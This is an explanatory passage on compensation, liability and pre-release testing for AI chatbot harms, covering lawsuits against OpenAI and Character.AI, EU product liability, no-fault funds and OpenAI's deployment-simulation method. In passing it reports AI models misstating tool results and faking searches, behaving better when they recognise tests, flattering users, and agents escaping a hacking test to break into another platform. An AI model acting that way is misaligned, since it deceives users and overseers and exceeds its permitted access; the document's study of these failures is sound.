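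## What is owed to the people harmed

Even if a company was right to release a chatbot, the people the chatbot harmed are still injured. Suppose the father who took ibuprofen with his blood thinner spends a week in hospital with internal bleeding. He could ask the company to acknowledge that its chatbot gave his daughter a wrong answer, fix the fault, and compensate him for his treatment, lost wages and pain. He could also ask it to share what it learned, by telling him how the failure happened and making sure the safer version reaches people like him.

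Victims often get one of these without the rest. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm representing clients who are suing OpenAI over a mass shooting, notes that Altman apologised publicly in the week before the lawsuits and that OpenAI has acknowledged it did not alert the police. The apology left the question of payment to the courts. In November 2026 four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over AI agents that allegedly acted without human control, for instance by getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, which could protect other organisations but would not pay those already affected for cleaning up.

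One non-user got some access to the information through a court order. She told a California court in April 2026 that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a hearing in May and to give his chat logs to her lawyers. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account when it first learned of the situation, but without the order she would probably never have seen what the chatbot told him.

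### Why pay when the release was justified

A person can act rightly and still owe money for the damage they cause. During a storm in 1905, the crew of a steamship in Duluth, Minnesota, kept it tied to a dock and replaced the ropes as they frayed. The ship pounded the dock and did $500 in damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the state's supreme court accepted that the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

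A developer that leaves a faulty chatbot running while engineers write the fix is in a similar position. It keeps its revenue and most of its users keep a useful service, but a few people's health is harmed as a result.

Later users also benefit, because someone else's injury made their chatbot safer. The developer can't bill each of them for compensation, but it can include the cost in the subscription price. The sum may be small. Suppose again that a chatbot harms someone once in every 100,000 uses and takes four days to fix. If an average injury costs $200,000, insuring a daily user for those four days costs $8. Most people would rather pay $8 than risk an uncompensated $200,000 loss, so compensation improves the user's prospects beforehand. Even a contractualist who judges risks by people's prospects therefore has a reason to arrange compensation before release. That reason is weaker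 once someone has been hurt by a chatbot released without it.

Having to pay also gives the developer a reason to be careful. That chatbot injured 35 people after the company had recognised the fault. At $200,000 each, their injuries cost $7 million. If the company earns $3 million over the same days, it will keep the service running unless it has to pay for the injuries.

This incentive can be too strong as well as too weak. A company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may withdraw a product that does more good than bad, especially if the product is free. Compensation also does not make a wrongful release acceptable, so xAI would still have been wrong to release a tool that could undress women in photographs even if it had paid them.

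### What happened after 1,060 incidents

Victims are seldom paid, as far as public records show. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined all 1,060 complete entries added before December 2024 to the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. They first read entries themselves and identified ten kinds of response from a sample of 200 incidents that had drawn a tangible response. They then had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo read each summary and its linked articles and mark which responses had occurred and who had made them.

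| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, ban, prosecution or dismissal | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| End of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

Some form of remedy followed 15 percent of the incidents, but that category includes both compensation and punishments such as fines, which usually go to the state. The top row also does not show that half the victims received an acknowledgement, because a statement could equally be a denial. Tesla, for example, answered a lawsuit over a crash by publishing vehicle logs that suggested driver error.

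In a test sample of 200 incidents that people had also labelled, the model correctly classified 87 percent of the responses and 79 percent of the parties involved. This is accurate enough to show that companies comment on incidents far more often than they pay compensation, but the small counts remain uncertain. If the model wrongly found compensation in only 3 percent of the entries without any, about 30 of the 65 compensation cases would be false.

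The repository relies mainly on press reports, which over-represent prominent cases and miss private settlements. The true share could be below 6 percent because famous victims are probably more likely to get paid, or above it because some payments are confidential. Recent incidents had also had little time to reach a settlement. For example, Xiao and colleagues list Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, which she filed in October 2024 and the company settled only in January 2026. The 6 percent is also a share of incidents, so the share of harmed people who were paid may differ.

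Affected users took legal action in 84 incidents, and affected non-users did so in 27. Neither group had much visible role in designing fixes or changing policy. The researchers did not measure whether victims learned what had gone wrong.

### What a claimant has to prove

A victim who can't persuade a company to pay has to find a legal rule that obliges it to. Three rules matter most.

| Rule | What the injured person must prove |
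|---|---|
| Negligence | The company had a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the injury |
| Strict product liability | The product was defective and the defect caused the injury |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the injury |

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one causes, even if one was not careless. Courts traditionally apply its most demanding form to activities such as blasting with explosives, which remain seriously dangerous even when done with great care. Extending that form to chatbots would be a large step. Strict product liability is narrower, because the claimant still has to prove a defect.

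Negligence law works well when the mistake is plain and the loss is easy to trace. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline knew its own policy, and the customer bought his tickets because of the answer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A user who sues over a chatbot's general tendency to flatter has a harder case, because they have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, often without access to the company's tests.

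California law gives a claimant two ways to prove a design defect. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or she can show that its design caused her injury, in which case the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In weighing those benefits and risks, a jury would consider whether a safer design was feasible. For the flattering GPT-4o update, the version that OpenAI restored is an obvious candidate, although it was also too flattering. A product can also be defective because it lacks a warning. The company's knowledge matters again here, because California requires warnings only about risks that the company knew of or could have known of at the time.

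AI companies have argued that these rules don't apply to them. Character.AI told a federal court in Florida that strict product liability covers tangible goods, not software. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claim on that ground, distinguishing defects in the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed (Morrison Foerster, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Bloomberg Government reported that the judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech.

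Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) traces the same reasoning to lawsuits over social media, in which courts examined how a product's design worked even if it was called a service. EPIC wants legislators to settle the matter, and its model bill sets out when companies are liable. It compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire. The comparison is fair for a feature, such as memory, that keeps a distressed person talking. It is harder to apply to a single piece of bad advice, because books also contain bad advice and courts rarely treat the ideas in them as defective products.

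Since January 2026, a company sued in California over harm from AI cannot defend itself by saying that the system acted autonomously. The company can still dispute whether the system caused the harm.

### When a chatbot is one influence among several

Under ordinary American rules, the claimant must show that the defendant's conduct more likely than not contributed to the injury. California juries ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but it generally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

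Statistics alone can produce odd results. If a chatbot never prevents or hastens a death that would have happened anyway, the chance that it made the difference in a particular case is

(risk with the chatbot − risk without it) ÷ risk with the chatbot.

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people in some group would die by suicide without the chatbot, and 14 do with it. The chance that the chatbot caused any given death is 4 in 14, or 29 percent. Courts normally require more than 50 percent, so all 14 families would lose, although the chatbot caused four of the deaths. If 25 died with the chatbot, the chance would be 60 percent and all 25 families would win, including ten whose relatives would have died anyway. A court could avoid both results by awarding each family 29 percent of its loss in the first case and 60 percent in the second. American courts have done something similar in some medical cases,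 but it is not the normal rule.

Evidence from an individual case can change those odds considerably. A chat log shows when someone first mentioned suicide, what the chatbot replied and whether the person followed its suggestions. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families suing OpenAI, says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who had spent three months in philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that Adam had shown risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times. Even if both claims are true, the chatbot could still have been one of several causes. But courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant and a death, so the family has to prove more than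 that the chatbot gave bad advice.

The chain is even longer when the victim did not use the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT had allegedly reinforced his delusions. The two deaths led to separate lawsuits. Daily Journal (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal judge to halt the suit over Soelberg's death while a state court heard the one over Adams's. The judge refused in April 2026 because he doubted that the state case would resolve all the issues. A jury might reasonably decide that ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide but that killing his mother was his own crime, or it might find OpenAI responsible for both deaths.

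In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A victim's widow responds that constitutional protection for speech does not excuse the company's conduct, as reported in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. What OpenAI could have known depends partly on how closely it monitored conversations, so basing liability only on knowledge would reward a company for not monitoring them.

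Physical injuries may be easier to trace. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. A doctor can estimate what earlier treatment would have achieved. The father who bled would be in a similar position, though OpenAI would point to its warnings and ask why his daughter hadn't called a pharmacist.

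### Where the lawsuits stand

The main group of American cases is in San Francisco. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* brought together twelve lawsuits against OpenAI from courts around the state. Most plaintiffs asked for this, with OpenAI's support, but Adam Raine's parents and First County Bank, which represents Suzanne Adams's estate, opposed it. Coordination lets families share the cost of experts and of searching what the petition estimated to be terabytes of data. It also delayed those who had sued first, because the court paused all twelve cases until a judge was available to oversee them.

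In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The rulings reported up to early December 2026 concern who hears the cases and who leads them. None decides whether ChatGPT was defective or caused anyone's death.

The plaintiffs allege defective design, negligence and failure to warn. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses one of the cases, in which the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide at 23, blame the upgrade to GPT-4o. More lawsuits followed in October. Tech Justice Law expects its new cases to join the coordinated proceeding. Two of them come from people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic. They are now recovering, so they can describe their injury themselves.

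The Character.AI cases ended sooner. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he killed himself in 2024. A court filing on 7 January 2026 disclosed that she had settled with the company, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News, which could not immediately obtain the terms. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement. The settlements spared five families a trial but left other families without a verdict on whether the product was defective. The judge had refused in July 2025 to let the companies appeal early, according to slides from George Mason University (2026), so no higher court reviewed her ruling on software either.

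Public officials can sue without proving that a chatbot caused one particular death. Bernard and Hendrix describe how eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over its safety claims in October 2026, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text but filing in eight different courts. Florida had brought a similar case in June, and California brought its own in November. The complaints cite examples from encouragement of suicide to poor tax advice, and allege that OpenAI broke a promise to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents.

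These suits could force changes and expose internal documents, but penalties in consumer cases often go to the state. A family that wants its medical bills paid usually needs restitution, a settlement fund or its own lawsuit.

Juries have held technology companies liable in comparable disputes. In March 2026, state courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts against social media companies over harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These verdicts don't bind a court hearing a chatbot case, but they probably make settlement more attractive to AI companies.

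### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation without proving that the company was careless, whether or not she used the product. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or personal data. A company cannot limit this liability by contract, so terms that cap payments at $100 would not apply to these claims.

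The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant documents if a claim is plausible. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. These rules would have helped Adam Raine's parents, because the company they accuse of shortening its safety testing holds the records.

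In most member states, a company still escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. OpenAI makes a similar claim about the limits of laboratory testing when it defends iterative deployment. The stronger that claim is, the less the first people harmed may recover. This defence would be weak for the flattering update, since tests for sycophancy already existed. A developer also controls a hosted chatbot after release, so it remains liable for faults it could have discovered later and failed to correct with an update.

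The directive also does not treat information as a product, so companies may argue that a harmful answer is content rather than a defect in software. It does not cover an invasion of privacy by itself, so a woman undressed in an image made with Grok would have to show a medically recognised injury or sue under another law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people who sue over an AI company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

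### Funds that pay without proof of fault

No-fault compensation pays injured people from a fund or insurer without proof that anyone did wrong. The best-known model is the American programme for vaccine injuries. In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove most manufacturers out of that market. Congress feared shortages, and in 1986 it passed a law that sent most claims to a fund financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against. An official table lists injuries and the period in which each must appear. If a claimant's injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause.

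Between 1988 and 2025, people filed about 28,000 petitions. Around 12,000 led to compensation and about 13,000 failed, including more than 5,000 that blamed vaccines for autism. The programme has paid over $5 billion including legal fees, or roughly $400,000 for each successful petition. Payment for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000, a limit Congress set in 1986 and has never adjusted for inflation.

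A no-fault fund does little for victims if it is strict about causation or severity. In the United States, COVID-19 vaccines came under a separate programme that gives people one year to file, requires stronger proof of causation and pays nothing for pain. By mid-2025 it had received about 14,000 claims over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments and had paid a few dozen. Britain's vaccine scheme pays a fixed £120,000, but only to people it assesses as at least 60 percent disabled.

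Medical research subjects also take risks so that others can learn. European Union law requires member states to have a system for compensating people injured in clinical trials. In Germany the sponsor must insure each participant for at least €500,000 against death or permanent disability. The United States has no such national requirement. Researchers who expose people to more than minimal risk only have to tell them beforehand whether any compensation is available. A presidential bioethics commission concluded in 2011 that injured subjects should not have to pay for their own care, and asked the government to study whether a national system was needed.

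National figures on payments to research subjects are scarce, but serious injuries appear to be rare in studies that aren't meant to treat their subjects. Cardon, Dommel and Trumble surveyed American investigators in the 1970s and counted 37 temporary disabilities and one permanent one among about 93,000 subjects in such studies. If the rate is still similar, compensating people for all of these injuries would add little to the cost of research.

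An AI fund could raise $80 million a year by charging ten cents for each of 800 million users, enough for 400 awards of $200,000. Deciding who qualifies would be much harder. A vaccine table can link some injuries to a dose because they are rare and usually appear within days of it. Many suicides would happen without chatbots, so a fund that paid every bereaved family whose relative had used one would mostly pay for deaths the chatbot did not cause.

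No-fault compensation suits injuries whose source is easy to identify. Robotaxis record crash data, xAI can trace an image that Grok posted, and the logs of an agent that broke into a company's servers may show what it did. It also suits labellers. Many countries already run no-fault insurance for injured employees, though it often excludes contractors and may not cover purely psychological injuries.

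A fund could pay modest sums for treatment when a clinician's assessment and the chat log both support a link between a conversation and the harm, and leave larger claims to the courts. The charge should also rise with the number of accepted claims involving a company's products, because if every developer pays the same ten cents, careful developers subsidise the others and none has a financial reason to improve.

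### Who would pay

A large developer can use its revenue to compensate many injured people, but a small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may go bankrupt after one verdict. Requiring both to carry insurance would protect victims, if insurers will sell it.

Some insurers are withdrawing cover for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, drafted what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for several of its specialist policies. Other firms, including the reinsurer Munich Re, sell cover designed for AI failures. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the amount much lower. If a court certified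 a class of a million users, even the full $300 million would come to only $300 each.

Insurers worry partly because one fault could cause many losses. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $10 million AI failure. It expects losses of $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, more than 20 in a year is very unlikely, so reserves of $200 million are nearly always enough. If all the customers rely on the same model and fail together, the expected loss is the same, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that the insurer owes $10 billion.

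Some harms would exceed anything a developer could pay. Economists call a company *judgment-proof* when it can't pay the damages a court might award. Suppose an AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If the company has only $100 billion, its expected payment is $100 million a year, so liability gives it reason to spend only a tenth as much on safety as the expected harm would justify. If the harm killed the potential claimants or brought down the courts, nobody would collect anything.

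The American nuclear industry has partly solved the problem of compensating victims when an accident costs more than one company can pay. Each reactor operator carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators have to contribute, which raises the total to about $16 billion. Congress decides how to handle any costs beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety, but it would also make careful companies pay for a rival's mistake. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been uninsurable disasters, so that the company pays while it still can. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and a jury can estimate how close it came to disaster.

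### Whether liability slows products or discourages disclosure

Developers object that liability will keep useful products off the market, as happened with whooping-cough vaccines. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that the development of new medical implants also fell sharply when lawsuits in the early 1990s made American suppliers of plastics and silicone wary of the implant business. But in a separate study of American states, they found that laws limiting doctors' liability were associated with fewer new medical devices, probably because doctors had less reason to buy safer ones. Liability can therefore discourage a risky product and encourage technology that reduces the risk.

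For chatbots, the objection is strongest against large, unpredictable damages, because a company can plan for a known charge per injury more easily than for a small chance of a billion-dollar verdict. The objection is a weak reason to pay nothing, since the injured person would then be subsidising the product.

The worry about disclosure is more serious for a practice that depends on learning from failures, because a published test showing that a developer's old model failed can serve as evidence for future plaintiffs. Adam Raine's parents used OpenAI's later results in their complaint. Many legal systems try to limit this effect. California does not let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence, but its supreme court held in 1974 that this rule doesn't apply to strict product liability. The families in San Francisco are making both kinds of claim, so OpenAI's repairs from autumn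 2025 could still become evidence of a defect.

Experience in hospitals suggests that admitting mistakes need not lead to more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began disclosing its errors and offering compensation when it judged itself at fault. Lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also declining elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. The comparison with AI is also limited because an AI company, unlike a hospital, may not know who was hurt.

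A company that hides a known danger may also face a stronger claim for failure to warn and, in some courts, punitive damages. Lawsuits can bring out records that the company would never have published. But settlements often keep their terms private. If the technical facts stay private as well, a victim's family gets its money but other developers learn nothing from the death. Courts could let the sum remain confidential and still require the company to report what failed, which versions were affected and how it tested the repair.

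## Ways to learn with fewer people harmed

Even if a company compensates the people it injures, it might have been able to learn the same things without injuring them. Under van de Poel's first condition, developers may learn from the public only if they have no other reasonable way to learn. By late 2026, they had more of these other ways to learn than when ChatGPT came out.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

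In June 2026 OpenAI announced Deployment Simulation, a method of estimating how often a new model will misbehave before the public can use it. The company outlined it in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave the details. It works like this:

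1. OpenAI picks messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it.
2. The candidate model, the one OpenAI is thinking of releasing, writes a new reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Another model grades each reply for the kinds already on the list. If 40 of 200,000 replies encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
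5. After the release, OpenAI grades real conversations with the new model in the same way and compares the result with the forecast.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details and included only people whose settings let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. They left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

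Replaying real conversations also makes tests harder for a model to recognise. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, which has made conventional tests less reliable. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classed nearly all the conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of replayed ones.

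### How accurate the forecasts were

The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might have been forecast as 15 or 6.7. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so in seven.

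The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at how it had behaved. The table shows six of the 20, as bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | Previous model, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
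| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results correctly predicted that the problem would triple. The worst miss was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The true rate was 21 times the forecast. That fault is fairly harmless, but the miss on emotional reliance is more worrying. The simulation predicted a slight improvement, but the rate went up two and a half times.

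Williams and colleagues found that the simulation had no overall advantage over the much easier method of assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. That assumption would have come closer to the actual rate on nine of the 20 behaviours. The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these behaviours, but it can't tell beforehand which they will be.

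Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated setting and the real product. The researchers estimated that, without those differences, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since corrected what they suspect was the main cause. They could test the audit for new problems on only one case, calculator hacking, because it was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in those releases. The audit would have caught it before GPT-5.1 introduced it.

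The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was common enough that replaying a few thousand conversations would probably have revealed it, if the grader had been told to look for it. OpenAI could then have learned of the problem without releasing the update to anyone.

### What a replay leaves out

The method still relies on earlier users, who had the original conversations with the old model. Replaying those conversations spares later users, but anyone hurt by the old model's replies was hurt before the replay began. The method helps less with a product that has no earlier users, or with a feature that changes what people ask for, as xAI's image editing did.

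The replay also tests only one reply at a time. If a teenager has confided in the old model for three months, the replay shows what the new model would say next, but not where three months with the new model would have led. OpenAI reports that in early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve its estimates of average rates. But the most serious cases in the lawsuits against OpenAI developed over weeks or months.

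Agents are harder to replay because they act on other computers. Running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without these resources, the figure was 11.6 percent.

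*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank also tests its customer-service agents on simulated customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the screening caught agents that failed to use their tools properly. But the tools that would change an account return made-up responses, so the screening doesn't show what would happen to a real account. The bank still bases its deployment decisions on results with live customers.

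People outside a developer can't replay its private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 and explicitly agreed to the publication of their anonymised chats. Replaying 100,000 of these chats gave forecasts that were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better in about 64 percent of comparisons. Part of the gap must be due to the age of the conversations, so a newer collection might do better. A developer could pay for one instead of relying on conversations from people who never changed a default setting.

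### Trying a model on fewer people

A replay can't show how people will react to a new model, so eventually someone has to use it. The company can limit how many people use it at first and choose who they are.

Employees are the easiest testers to reach. They know the model is new, and they can talk to the engineers, as the staff who tried OpenAI's long-running model did before the company paused it. Outside volunteers have agreed to more than ordinary users have, especially if the company tells them what it has and hasn't tested. Paid testers get something in return for the risk, but someone who needs the money may accept a risk that a richer person would refuse. A company that hires testers where wages are low may also treat them as it treated the people who label harmful material.

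A gradual release to randomly chosen users spreads the early risk more evenly, but it usually exposes them without asking. A robotaxi company that starts in one city moves the risk to that city's pedestrians, and a passenger who volunteers for a ride can't accept that risk for them. Similarly, a woman who volunteers to test a chatbot can't accept the risk for her family, but her children would also be affected if it persuaded her to stop taking her medication.

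Small trials reduce harm mainly because fewer people encounter a fault before someone finds it. This only works if each trial lasts long enough for the harm to appear. A delusion that takes two months to develop won't show up in a one-week trial, however many people take part.

The testers also have to resemble the people who will use the product. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's users write in Swahili, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice to one in 100 of them, or one in 10,000 of all users. A trial of 3,000 randomly chosen conversations would include about 30 in Swahili and would probably miss the problem. A trial conducted only in English would miss it at any size. A trial of 300 conversations in Swahili would have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

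A company can learn more from a small trial by testing more heavily where it expects trouble. If it expects trouble with people at risk of psychosis or suicide, that would mean recruiting the people the model might hurt most. Testing with simulated patients, or with clinicians playing patients, puts nobody in danger. These tests can miss what real patients would do, but a company can use them to find the more obvious faults before it involves anyone vulnerable.

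### How little a clean trial proves

Even a perfectly representative trial says little about rare harm. If a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, the chance that it gets through n independent uses without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians usually ask which values of p would make such a clean result unlikely, with a chance of less than 5 percent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3 when p is small, so

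p ≈ 3/n.

A company that sees no failures in 3,000 uses can be 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000, a result known as the *rule of three*. The company can't conclude that the rate is zero, or even low enough for a product with a million uses a day.

| Uses without a failure | Rate the trial rules out | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
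| 300 | 1 in 100 or more | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 or more | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 or more | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million or more | 0.1 |

The rule also assumes that the uses are independent and that the company notices every failure. If 30 volunteers each use a chatbot 100 times, the trial covers 3,000 uses, but it has tested only 30 people if the danger depends on a person's susceptibility. OpenAI's study of 981 volunteers was large for its kind, but by the company's later estimate, a group of 981 typical users would include, on average, fewer than one who shows signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

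Replaying conversations makes much larger samples practical, but it has the same problem. OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one, because an audit might miss a single odd reply. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably detect anything that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, and allowing for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, they could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000 conversations. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

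Developers look for rarer failures by trying to provoke them. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in ordinary use. Some rare failures will therefore still reach the public before developers find them, and the number of people they hurt depends partly on how many companies have to discover each one for themselves.

### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it, and United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

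The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use it to report mistakes and close calls, including their own, to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names, alerts the authorities to urgent hazards and publishes reports in a searchable public database. The Federal Aviation Administration generally won't penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing.

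AI developers could prevent injuries by telling each other about the faults they find. If ten developers' systems have the same fault and each developer recognises it only after five injuries, 50 people get hurt. If the first developer to recognise it tells the others, the total could be little more than five. But the others have to act on what they hear, and OpenAI had not acted on Anthropic's test for sycophancy.

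Any airline crew member can report safety concerns without going through the airline, whereas the OpenAI employees who worried about the flattering update had an internal Slack channel.

### What developers have to report in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to developers of the most computationally demanding models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

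- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person is killed or injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

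None of these covers a chatbot that gives one family bad advice about ibuprofen or one that undresses women in photographs. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena argue that the list may also leave out a serious break-in. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal test of hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was physically hurt, so only the rule about deception could apply, and it is hard to say whether the agents deceived anyone or just used every means they had. Arnold and Llerena object that the state would need a report to find out. Mission Local reported that at a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The chair of the committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying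 with the law.

Very few people see the reports Cal OES receives, which are exempt from requests under the state's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but CalMatters (2025) noted that these copies may leave out whatever companies call trade secrets. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly summary with anonymised totals. Members of the public can report incidents confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but only permits it to review the public's.

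This is nearly the reverse of the aviation system, which hides the reporter's name and publishes what happened. A developer reading California's yearly summary may learn that someone had a certain kind of incident, but it probably won't learn enough to check its own models for the same fault. Even a full report doesn't have to contain much more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to ask further questions, such as how the company detected the incident, how long it took to contain and whether there were earlier signs.

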